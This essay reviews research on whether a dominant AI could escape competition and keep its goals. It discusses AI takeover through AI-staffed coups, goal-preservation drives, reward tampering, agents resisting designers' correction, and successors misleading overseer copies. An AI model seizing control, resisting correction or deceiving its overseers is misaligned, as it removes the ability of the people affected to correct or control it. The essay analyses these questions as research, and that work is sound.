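| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a wider gap on those whose questions are secret. Developers of open models may tune them more closely to public tests, in which case the smaller figures understate how far behind those models are.

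Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also estimated the gap in the length of task that open and closed models can complete. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though short trends like these often change.

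All of these lags could be underestimates, because Raschka compares public releases and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company used a model internally for two months before selling it, a public gap of three months would mean a real gap of five. *Superintelligence* describes a longer concealed lead. British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, and academics rediscovered and published them in 1976 and 1978.

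The evidence also comes from a period in which AI can't yet do all of a researcher's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The small gap between competitors today is evidence that no one has a decisive advantage yet, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen after crossover, when small differences might start to widen.

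### Dominance without fast self-improvement

An agent could also become dominant by taking over a state that already has an army and a tax system. Coups usually depend on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse to take part. If AI systems did most of those jobs and obeyed one controller, whether a person or another AI, far fewer people could stop a coup by refusing. Control of the systems the state relied on would be enough, even if someone else had better AI.

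Some commenters on Grace's guide compared an AI takeover with the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each begun by a few hundred men. Others pointed out that disease killed many of the defenders and that local rebels did much of the fighting. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could use allies too, for example by advising one side in a war between human factions and being in charge by the end.

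An agent that controlled one state would still face the others. Assadi considers how a single country might conquer the rest without an intelligence explosion. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country with 15% today to perhaps 95%. That estimate seems too high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15% to about 76%.

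Even an agent with 95% of the wealth might not be able to dominate the others. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. Conversely, if only one country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the others with little change in its share of wealth.

Several powers, or several AIs, might instead bind themselves to an agreement. But no court can hold a sovereign state to its promises, and a state often can't prove its strength without exposing a weakness. The United States, for example, might find it hard to show that its nuclear forces would survive an attack without revealing how to attack them. Assadi suggests that cryptographic methods might one day let a party prove one fact about itself and reveal nothing else. Yudkowsky mentions in passing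 that AIs might also be able to inspect one another's source code before signing.

Agreements sometimes hold without a central enforcer. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots, and moved along one place each day. Everyone got a turn at the best places, and each fisher had a reason to watch for cheats. Bostrom describes how a moral code could spread worldwide in a similar way, if its followers treated one another better than outsiders and could tell who was following it. Joining would then benefit even those who cared nothing for the code.

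A binding agreement could end the competition between its members, but the group, like a world republic, would act on a bargain among several sets of goals, so Premise 5 would apply to it only loosely.

### How much dominance ends selection?

A large lead is not enough to free an agent from selection. Suppose an agent is 8 times ahead of a rival that doubles every month, and it slows its growth to spend resources on something it values. If it now doubles every two months, the rival catches up in six months. If the agent were about 8,000 times ahead, the rival would catch up in about 26 months. A lead a thousand times larger therefore delays the rival by only 20 more months.

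A leader that foresees this may never slow down, just as Bostrom's local powers might give up their policies before any rival overtook them. Premise 4 therefore depends on an agent's ability to stop its rivals from growing, or to make their growth harmless, rather than on the size of its lead.

Stopping every rival might not take control of everything, but it would take a good deal of control, because rivals can grow in many ways. An agent that controlled the supply of advanced chips could hold back most AI developers for some years, but it would also have to watch for better algorithms, secret factories and new kinds of hardware. A commenter on Grace's guide argued that a singleton could specialise in blocking dangerous evolutionary changes and leave the rest of life alone. Christiano doubted that such a limited power would matter much, and was not sure what it would mean.

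An agent needs much more ability to become dominant than to survive once it is dominant. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counts an AI's skill at hacking or strategic planning as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. But a patient, well-coordinated agent with no opponents could spread through much of the accessible universe with roughly human intelligence. A dominant agent could therefore survive after giving up most of its abilities, as long as it kept those needed to stop new rivals from arising.

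A dominant agent would also have to stay dominant for a very long time. Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years before breaking up into competing states, and that would still be only a tiny fraction of the time life on Earth has left. The successor states would inherit the world that government had shaped, but competition would again influence what they became.

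## Would an agent that rewrites itself keep its goals?

An agent that stayed dominant for a million years would redesign itself many times, and premise 5 requires its goals to survive every redesign. Having no rivals doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the haulier with no competitors spends a tenth of its income on astronomy, and each year has a 5% chance of accidentally dropping this aim in a reorganisation. The chance that it still funds astronomy is about 36% after 20 years and 8% after 50. The haulier would not have directed this change, even though it had no rivals. To direct its own development, an agent needs criteria for choosing among possible changes, and those criteria must survive the changes it makes.

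### Judging a change by present goals

The best-known reason to expect goals to survive comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. One is to protect their utility functions, which give each outcome a number that represents how much the agent wants it.

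Suppose a robot wants only to play chess and expects to play 1,000 games this year. Its owner offers to make it want to play checkers too, after which it would play 600 games of chess and 400 of checkers. The altered robot would be just as satisfied with that mix. But the present robot makes the decision, and it values only chess, so it compares 1,000 games with 600 and refuses. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) also uses chess and checkers to illustrate the argument.

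A faster algorithm helps an agent for the rest of its existence, but a slight accidental change to its goals could make it work against its present goals for just as long. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, therefore expects self-improving systems to study themselves closely and state their goals explicitly before they change much. He doubts that designers could prevent self-modification, because a system averse to editing its own code could build a second machine to do the work.

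In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the same tendency "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An AI whose final goal is to deliver parcels will readily stop buying lorries if drones are cheaper. Bostrom also suggests that for software able to switch bodies and swap memories, keeping its final goals could matter more than keeping any particular program running. The parcel AI could start a better successor with the same goals and then shut itself down without losing anything it cared about.

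The argument depends on the agent having consistent goals, and Omohundro and Bostrom differ on how far an agent would go to become consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. In markets and in nature, competitors exploit such inconsistencies when they find a way. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to go further and remove every inconsistency it has the resources to remove. Bostrom sees no general reason for this, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet an exploiter may save effort by tolerating some incoherence. A dominant agent would have few exploiters to fear, so it might never develop the precise utility function that, according to the argument, it would protect.

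### Reasons to change goals deliberately

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may have reason to change its own final goals. Two of them depend on other agents, so they matter less once an agent is dominant.

| Reason | Example | For a dominant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Social signalling | It adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that partners will trust it | It has little need of partners |
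| Social preferences | Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them | The reason remains only if it cares what they want |
| Preferences about its own goals | It wants to become an agent that compassion motivates | The reason is unchanged |
| Storage costs | It deletes part of a long utility function that it will probably never use | The reason remains, but storage may be cheap |

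*Rational agents have universal drives* also describes cases in which an agent might change its goals under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might prefer altered goals to destruction. In each case the agent still decides by its present goals, which favor a successor that shares some of them over no successor. No one would be strong enough to impose such a bargain on a dominant agent.

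However, changes an agent made to its goals while it had competitors could still shape its conduct long after the competition ended. Suppose an AI makes promise-keeping a final goal to win an alliance and later becomes powerful enough not to need its allies. It would judge any proposal to drop promise-keeping by its current goals, which include promise-keeping, so it would have reason to refuse.

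Humans don't guard their goals very strictly. Bostrom gives the example of people who don't much like children but decide to have one because they expect to love the child once it exists. They may have wanted all along to become people who love their child, in which case the decision fits the third row of the table. But people also let their values drift without any such plan. Humans are the most intelligent agents anyone has observed, so intelligence alone evidently doesn't make an agent guard its goals strictly. Omohundro's argument applies best to agents that plan far ahead with a stable utility function, and designers might or might not build AI that way.

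### Would an agent without rivals become inert?

Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that any designed superintelligence will eventually simplify its own utility function and stop doing anything useful. If this is right, an agent that escaped selection would stop developing.

Menezes illustrates the argument with a sliding puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles and one gap fill a three-by-three grid. An AI loses a point for each step and gains 100 points if it puts the tiles in order. From a position two moves from the solution, it can score at most 98. If the AI can also edit its utility function, it could replace it with one that returns infinity for every arrangement of the tiles. No higher score is possible, so the AI would have no reason to move a tile again.

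Protective barriers would only delay this outcome, because a superintelligence could by definition find ways around them that its designers couldn't foresee. Menezes concludes, paradoxically, that better protection makes a designed AI dangerous for longer, because the AI is dangerous while it is more capable than people but can't yet defeat the protection. The longer period also gives the AI more time to start an evolutionary process. Menezes thinks evolved systems would not become inert, because evolution removes those that fail to persist.

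The puzzle shows that the AI could edit its function, but not that it would choose to. Editing looks better when 98 points under the old function are compared with infinity under the new one. But if the AI scores both options with the old function, and editing counts as one step, then editing and leaving the tiles alone scores −1, while solving the puzzle scores 98. The AI would then reject the edit for the same reason that the chess robot rejects checkers.

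### Which goals judge the future?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this disagreement into a mathematical question. In their model, an agent can rewrite its decision rule or its utility function at every step. It adds up the utility it expects at each future step, with later steps counting for less. They compare three ways for the agent to do this sum:

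- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that its future self will act as it would now, whatever it has changed.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

One of their examples is an AI that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility at each step is a reward between 0 and 1. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 forever, whatever happens on the board.

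Suppose each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so a steady utility of *u* has a total value of *u*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*u*. The AI now earns an average reward of 0.5. If it typed the command, it would stop caring about chess and its reward would fall to 0.1.

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Types the command |
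| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Plays on |

The ignorant agent is at risk because it might type the command by accident, or damage its own circuits, without expecting any loss. Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best possible decision rule, every version it turns itself into will act equally well by the original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as running faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that judges modifications by its present utility function won't change that function. That proof relies on the assumption that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, which the later theorem doesn't require.

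Menezes's conclusion therefore fits hedonistic agents but not realistic ones. Even a hedonistic agent might not become inert. Everitt and colleagues warn that it could still care about surviving so that it can keep enjoying its maximum utility, and that it might be hard to stop. The difference between 10 and an infinite score matters because an agent that receives 1 at each step gains by lasting longer.

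The theorem also doesn't guarantee useful behaviour. The chess AI's original goal was to receive reward, and a realistic agent might keep that goal while tampering with the program that sends the reward. Omohundro similarly distinguishes a robot whose goal is to win games from one whose goal is to raise the number in its win counter. The second robot can increase the number directly and never play again. Menezes may be right about how such a machine would behave, even though its goal never changed.

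The result assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and correctly predicts their effects. This is a strong assumption, which might hold for a one-line command but not for a complete redesign. Everitt and colleagues also describe drawbacks to an agent keeping its goals. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal. If its designers meant its utility function to change as it learned about human values, it may modify itself to stop learning. Premise 5 would be true of such an agent, but an early mistake would shape its later development.

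### Trusting a smarter successor

An agent can't predict every decision of a more capable successor, since it would gain little from the successor if it could. It therefore has to trust that the successor will use its greater intelligence for the same goals. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this requirement "Vingean reflection". Researchers say that an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or better versions of itself, which create further versions. *Tiling agents*, a short entry on LessWrong, asks how the original could trust that the whole series will keep similar goals.

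To be safe, an agent might start a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be good. Suppose the successor, in turn, takes an action only after proving that the action is good. The first agent must then prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms and rules, the first agent has to prove that its own system of reasoning is trustworthy.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out for any consistent formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs. By the theorem, if such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for some statement *P*, it can also prove *P*. A system that trusted all its own proofs could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". It could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

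An agent could give its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is sound. But if every generation did this, the agent's deductive power would keep shrinking. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to build an endless series of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The paper also considers letting a second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean that some parts of its code stay off limits. Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and offers two logics that avoid it.

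Dropping the demand for justification creates a different problem. For example, an AI might have to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today's version leaves the job to tomorrow's version because it trusts its future self, and tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. *Embedded Agency* calls this the procrastination paradox and concludes that agents who trust their future selves without reason tend to be untrustworthy.

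Most useful trust rests on evidence short of proof, as when an airline buys a new engine after thousands of hours of tests. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers such an agent when it slightly misjudges its future choices. The error carries over to the final guarantee at the same size, so the guarantee stays imperfect unless the agent learns to make the error vanish.

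*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts approximate trust over a limited period. An agent might, for example, trust its successor for a year and then test it again. The Löbian obstacle is therefore a reason to expect some risk each time a dominant agent redesigns itself, but only a weak reason to expect it to lose its goals. A dominant agent that insisted on certainty could keep its present design, and no rival would overtake it.

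### When goals depend on outdated concepts

An agent may preserve the exact wording of its goal and still discover that the goal assumes something false about the world. In the late eighteenth century, many chemists thought heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. Suppose someone at that time had built a machine to store as much caloric as possible. Once the machine learned modern physics, it would know that caloric doesn't exist. It might decide to maximise thermal energy or temperature instead. These are different aims, since a tonne of cool water holds more thermal energy than a cup of boiling water, and the original goal doesn't determine which to choose.

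Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent may need to translate its goals when its ontology (its account of what exists) changes. In his main argument, he treats goals and intelligence as separable. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could care only about calculating the digits of pi.

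According to the obliqueness thesis, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but the result still depends on where the agent started. This contradicts both the claim that values stay neatly separate from intelligence as an agent becomes more capable and the opposite claim that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goals.

Besides changing concepts, another argument for the thesis is that reflection exposes similarities a person hadn't noticed. Someone may believe that a perfect copy of them would be a different person because it contained different atoms. If they learn that two atoms of the same kind in the same state are physically indistinguishable, they may come to care about the copy as they care about themselves. People could describe this change as a new belief about identity or as a new value, and it isn't obvious which is right.

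An agent's choices alone often can't separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose an AI keeps lorries off a mountain road. It may believe that a blockage has a 10% chance of happening and would be a loss of 200 units, or that the chance is 20% and the loss 100. The expected loss is 20 units in both cases, so the AI makes the same choice. A designer who wanted to freeze the AI's values but let its beliefs improve would need to distinguish them.

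A third argument comes from logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method's proof system can never settle some statements, so two reasoners can permanently give them different probabilities. These probabilities resemble values in that respect, but a reasoner keeps revising them to fit its other estimates, as it would beliefs. Defenders of the obliqueness thesis take this as a sign that realistic agents, which can't work out every consequence of what they know, won't have a clean separation between fixed goals and changing beliefs.

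These arguments seem strongest for goals that people state in everyday terms, such as protecting human lives. An agent with that goal might have to decide whether an uploaded mind counts as a human life. The arguments are weaker for a goal like calculating the digits of pi, because a better theory of physics wouldn't change the digits. The thesis also leaves open how much values would change, and a small change might leave most of an agent's behavior unchanged.

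Such a change isn't always value drift, because the agent might have approved of it beforehand. The caloric machine, for instance, might have accepted any translation that kept buildings warm. Premise 5 could then hold in a looser form, in which the agent's original goals and ways of reasoning together determine its later goals. But nobody could predict those later goals from the original ones alone.

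### Copies, checks and safety pacts

If an agent's goals are stored in a separate file, the simplest way it could protect them is to copy the file and check the copies. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted before the next check. If the agent keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of an error in that bit falls to about 3 in a million. With five copies, it falls to about 1 in 100 million. This assumes the copies fail independently, so they shouldn't all be stored in one building.

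Error correction preserves the text of the goals, but it doesn't determine what "heat" or "human life" should mean after the agent's concepts change. It is also harder to use if goals and knowledge are mixed together throughout a system. The agent could store a perfect copy of the entire system, but the version that keeps learning would still change, and its goals might drift.

A stored version of the agent could still judge later changes. Bostrom's safety pacts, which let trusted agents reverse unwelcome changes, could use such a version. An upload could appoint its own copy as overseer and let the copy undo the upload's changes within a set period. If the haulier's AI dropped astronomy during an upgrade, the earlier copy could notice the missing telescopes and restore the previous version.

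The overseer has to understand the agent it is judging. A much more intelligent successor might mislead the overseer, or have good reasons the overseer couldn't follow. The effects of some changes might also appear only after the period for reversal had ended. Adding overseers helps less if they are all copies of the same agent, since they would probably make the same mistakes.

An agent could take smaller steps so that each version was simple enough for the previous one to check, but small changes can add up. If each of 100 upgrades cut spending on astronomy by 1%, spending would fall to about 37% of its original level, yet a version that compared itself only with the previous one would find just a 1% drop. A check against the first version would reveal the full decline, provided the first version could still make sense of the world.

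Bostrom considers the related problem of how a singleton that spreads through space could keep its distant colonies loyal. It could give every colonising system a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on. It could also check more strictly as technology improved, so that the probability of defection fell towards zero.

Whether the goals last depends on how fast the risk of losing them falls from one generation to the next. If each generation has a constant 1% chance of losing its goals, the chance that they survive 100 generations is about 37%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the total risk stays below 2%, however many generations follow. But if the risk falls only to 1/2% in the second generation, 1/3% in the third and so on, the goals will eventually be lost, though they have about an 87% chance of surviving a million generations.

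Unlike Dai's cautious developers, a dominant agent could safely spend ten years testing an upgrade or decline it altogether. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might refrain from developing technologies that could threaten it. It might also accept less intelligence if the drawbacks of gaining more outweighed the benefits. As an extreme example, the sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after fixing itself permanently to a rock.

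Delay can't remove every danger. An agent might still decay while it waited, its parts might come into conflict, and an overseer with the power to reverse changes could become another source of conflict.

### What existing AI systems can show

Experimenters can test whether a language model resists changes to its values, drifts from its instructions during a long task or passes traits to other models through its output. Each test bears on a different part of premise 5. A model that resisted retraining might be protecting a goal, as Omohundro predicts, or imitating text about machines that do so. A model that drifted might have lost track of its instructions without rejecting them. If a successor picked up unintended traits from another model's output, its designer would have to check the training data as well as the stated goals.

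None of these situations quite matches the choice that Everitt and colleagues analyse. Their agent has a definite utility function, knows what each modification will do and decides whether to make it. People usually decide how to retrain a language model, and nobody can read a complete utility function from its parameters. Results from such models would therefore be better evidence of how easily training can change goals than of what a superintelligent agent would choose.

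Coding agents that edit their own programs come closer to self-directed change. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study systems that grow a tree of modified versions and concentrate on those that score best on programming tests. They found that a version's score can be a poor predictor of how much it can improve itself further. The title refers partly to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial according to its current utility function. Coding agents use test scores instead of proofs, and people choose the tests, whereas a dominant agent would have to choose its own.

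An agent can choose worse successors even if its test for them stays fixed. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a system can get worse at its true objective as it improves on an imperfect substitute, without any change to its goals. Suppose an AI wants parcels to reach customers and chooses between possible successors by counting how many parcels each one scans as delivered. It might choose a successor that scans parcels as delivered before they leave the depot. A dominant agent would have no rivals whose success might expose the mistake, as with the faulty tests that Lo and Zhao warn about.

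## Would selection return, or would the agent decay without it?

The haulier with no competitors could keep its interest in astronomy through every reorganisation and still lose control of what the firm became. Suppose head office gives more lorries to depots that report more deliveries, and large depots open branches run by people they trained. Depots that exaggerate their figures will grow and pass the habit on to their branches. After some years most depots will exaggerate, even though no rival forced this on the firm and nobody at head office wanted it.

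The selection term of the Price equation is zero for a single agent, but it can be well above zero for the parts inside that agent. Selection could also return among copies the agent sends far away. If the agent suppressed selection everywhere, it might lose abilities that selection used to maintain.

### Competition among the parts

*God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay in the governance magazine *Palladium*, argues that no singleton could stay unified. An agent large enough to run the world has to divide its work, and each division needs resources. If the agent can't tell whether heavy industry or self-replicating nanotechnology is better for building things, it may have to try both on a large scale, and the two programmes will compete for space and materials. In an ordinary state, a foreign threat gives such factions a reason to cooperate, but a world power faces none, so each faction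 tries to gain independence from the others. If they go to war, they will drop any value that doesn't help them win.

The evidence for this comes mostly from human institutions, such as intelligence agencies, armies and cities. The people in them have careers and loyalties of their own, which the parts of an AI might lack. Division of labour doesn't cause conflict by itself, since a heart and a liver do different jobs without competing for blood. Palladium also appeals to Löb's theorem and similar results, but an agent can trust its parts and successors on evidence weaker than proof.

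*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that selection would return even in an AI without factions. It uses "code" for any stable pattern stored in a machine, including the physical arrangement of its circuits. Hardware wears out, so an AI that maintains itself has to keep replacing parts, and the replacements differ in small ways that nobody designed. Some differences happen to keep a part in use for longer or get its code copied more often, and code with these advantages becomes more common whatever the AI's goals are. An AI that appears to be a single agent is therefore a population of variants. According to the essay, anyone who denies that it would evolve must assume that none of its quadrillions of variants ever has any advantage.

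The essay compares such patterns to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reproduces in the cat. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but never notices that its behaviour benefits the parasite.

It seems implausible that every variant's advantage is exactly zero, but the argument doesn't establish how fast the patterns would spread. Suppose the AI replaces its servers every five years, and one server in 100,000 has a quirk that makes the AI 3% more likely to reproduce that server's pattern at each replacement. The quirk would take about 390 replacements, or nearly 2,000 years, to reach half of all servers. After 1,100 years, it would still be in fewer than 1% of them, so an AI that inspected its servers would have centuries to notice it. But if the quirk were in software that the AI recopied every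 minute, 390 rounds would take six and a half hours.

The AI could also remove heredity, one of Lewontin's three conditions. If a factory makes every server from the same checked design, a server that happens to last longer doesn't cause the factory to make more like it. The factory's own machines might change over time, so the AI would have to check those too.

Commenters on the essay raised similar objections. One pointed out that computers already copy software perfectly an enormous number of times a day. Another suggested that a fixed central controller, protected by redundant copies, could run other systems that were free to adapt. The author replied that correcting a flipped bit is easy because there is an original to compare it with, but a system that keeps learning has no such original. This reply is convincing for the parts that learn, but it matters less if those parts can't copy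 themselves, because a pattern that arises in one of them then can't spread.

The essay predicts that evolution within a self-sustaining AI would cause human extinction within hundreds of years at most, while one commenter thought the effect might be too small to measure before the Sun dies. Neither calculated the rate of evolution, so it is hard to prefer either estimate.

Anthony Berglas describes a quicker form of internal competition in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. He accepts that natural selection would not apply to a single AI with no competitors, but doubts that this state would be stable, because software consists of components that are kept or discarded separately. For example, when an AI obtains a better program for proving theorems, it stops using the old one. Components that are good at getting used would eventually make up the whole system.

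This needn't take control away from the AI. If it chooses theorem provers by how well they prove theorems, it is acting as a breeder. It starts to lose control when a component can influence the choice in some other way, as the depots did. For example, a planning program that also estimates how useful planning is could recommend more computing power for itself, and the AI might keep the program because of that recommendation.

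### How bodies restrain their cells

Bostrom proposes that a singleton regulate internal competition, using taxes, subsidies and a few bans to determine which kinds of agent do well. Bostrom adds that it wouldn't have to forbid experiments, because it could step in later if one threatened its constitution. In the 2005 note, Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that uses evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity when this helps it achieve its goals.

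Animals show that a large system can restrain competition among its parts. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and a cell that divided faster than its neighbours would leave more descendants. Several things usually prevent this. The body grows from a single cell, so its cells start with almost the same genes. Only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation, so a skin cell normally gains no lasting advantage by multiplying. Cells with badly damaged DNA often kill themselves, and the immune system destroys some of those that don't.

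Cancer occurs when these restraints fail. A cell acquires mutations that let it keep dividing, its descendants acquire more, and natural selection within the body favours the lineages that best evade control. The lineage usually dies with its host, but one tumour that dogs pass to each other by mating has outlived the dog it came from by thousands of years.

Larger organisms can be better at restraining their own cells. Elephants have many more cells than people and live for decades, yet they seem to get cancer less often. One likely reason is that they have about twenty copies of a gene that helps make damaged cells stop dividing or die, while humans have one. Similarly, a large AI might be no harder to hold together than a small one if its safeguards grew with it.

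The comparison is limited in two ways. Bodies have these defences because natural selection acted on a great many bodies, and those that controlled their cells badly left fewer offspring. A lone agent can't learn from the deaths of others like it, so it would have to design its defences by foresight. Bodies' defences also need to last only a lifetime, and even so, about two in five Americans get cancer at some point. If the risk stayed at 40% for every 80 years, someone who lived for 800 years would have only a 0.6% chance of avoiding cancer.

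Reproduction solves this second problem by starting again from one cell. An AI could similarly rebuild all its parts from one checked copy at regular intervals. It would lose whatever the parts had learned unless it first decided which lessons to keep, and it could mistake a harmful pattern for a useful lesson and preserve it. A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested a more drastic version, in which an AI that couldn't prevent drift would destroy itself on a set date and leave humanity to build a new one. That might suit an AI whose goal is human welfare, but the AI would give up self-direction.

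### Distant descendants

Regulation gets harder with distance. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonists who spread between "oases", places such as stars where resources are concentrated. A seed lands at an oasis, builds an economy there and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases, so whoever arrives first keeps them.

Colonization then selects for speed. If some colonists can move ahead of the rest without dying out, they become the new leading edge, and their descendants settle the oases beyond it. Eventually, everyone at the leading edge travels at the highest average speed that colonists can sustain, whatever the first colonists wanted. Suppose one lineage averages 10% of the speed of light and another averages 9.9% because it devotes a few resources to art. After 100,000 years, the second is 100 light years behind and finds most of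 the good oases taken.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) describes colonists at that edge who spend hardly anything on luxuries, use up each oasis as fast as they can and accept great risks. On average, only one of the seeds an oasis sends out survives to settle another. Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that the paper's assumptions will fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants well.

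The race begins only if colonists differ. Hanson accepts that a strong central government could prevent it by keeping nearly all colonists alike for a million years, with each working to stop variation in its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self. This control has to start early, because later and better ships can overrun a colony that breaks the rules only while the home economy is still growing or technology is still improving quickly. If rebels are 10,000 light years away and averaging 10% of the speed of light, a fleet averaging 11% needs a million years to catch them.

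Besides using loyal colonists and checking copies ever more strictly, Bostrom suggests that a singleton could put off wide-ranging colonisation until it could guarantee its own stability. Waiting would lose it some resources, since galaxies drift out of reach as the universe expands, but no rival could get ahead of it. Even colonists who cared only about winning might wait for a time. In two cases Hanson analysed, they should launch no seeds until growth at home had slowed.

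The risk of defection, like the risk of losing goals, adds up over many generations if it stays constant, but the total stays small if the risk halves with each generation. However, each generation of colonies involves many copies. The table shows the chance of at least one defection, starting from a risk of one in a million per copy.

| New colonies in each generation | Risk per copy stays constant | Risk per copy halves each generation |
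|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% after a million generations | Under 2 in a million, forever |
| 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on | 63% after 144 generations | About 12 in a million, forever |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | 65% after 20 generations | 63% after a million generations |

The middle row is the most realistic for a sphere of colonies that expands at a steady speed, because its surface area grows with the square of its radius. Colonies can't keep doubling for long, since even at the speed of light they would reach new territory too slowly. Halving the risk each generation would therefore be enough, if the agent could do it.

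The agent would have difficulty verifying that the risk had halved. To be 95% confident from tests alone that the risk is below one in a million, it needs about three million trials without a defection. Ten generations later, it would need about three billion. The calculations also assume that copies fail independently. If they all share an undiscovered flaw that only shows up far from home, many could defect at once.

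Longer journeys reduce the number of generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, in which short hops lead to many generations and strong selection, with long-range settlement, which takes few generations. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across. An agent that crossed it in hops of 10 light years would need about 10,000 successive generations, and a one-in-a-million risk in each would add up to about 1%. With hops of 1,000 light years, the total risk would be about 0.01%. Longer journeys may be slower or lose more seeds, but that matters much less to an agent that isn't racing anyone.

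A single defection also need not end the agent's control over all its territory. In Hanson's model, even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself against invading seeds using far fewer resources than the invader. A colony that defected deep inside settled territory would have nowhere to expand, but one at the edge could start a race into the empty space beyond. The agent would then no longer be dominant everywhere, but it might keep control of the region behind the frontier and continue to direct its own development there.

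### The work of staying dominant

Even an agent with loyal parts and loyal colonies would still need to be able to deal with new threats. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) argues that this need would shape the agent's goals. The essay accepts that a superintelligence could have a trivial goal, such as making paperclips. But it predicts that agents that value intelligence for its own sake would outcompete the paperclip maker, because the paperclip maker has to keep working out what "paperclip" means as its understanding of physics changes, and resist changes that would make its motives more adaptable.

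According to the essay, the strongest objection to its argument is that an AI with a trivial goal might become a singleton by disabling everyone else, then stop improving. The essay answers that the AI would still have to repair itself, control its descendants, look out for anything new and prepare for threats it couldn't fully model. All of this takes intelligence, so eliminating its rivals would not remove the pressure to become more intelligent.

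Supporters of this argument compare a dominant AI with Rome, the Mongol khanate or the British Empire, each of which was unrivalled in some region for a time. Britain was extremely inventive at its height, but it then stagnated and its empire broke up into parts that went on competing. On this view, a dominant AI that stopped improving would break up in the same way.

The comparison between a dominant AI and these empires is weak on the points that matter most. Rome had Persia and the Germanic peoples on its borders, and Britain had to deal with Germany and the United States. These foreign powers could attack the empires, support their rebels or develop better technology. The empires' rulers also grew old and died, and each succession could change policy. A dominant AI would have no foreign rivals and would not age or need a successor, although rebellion from within would still be possible.

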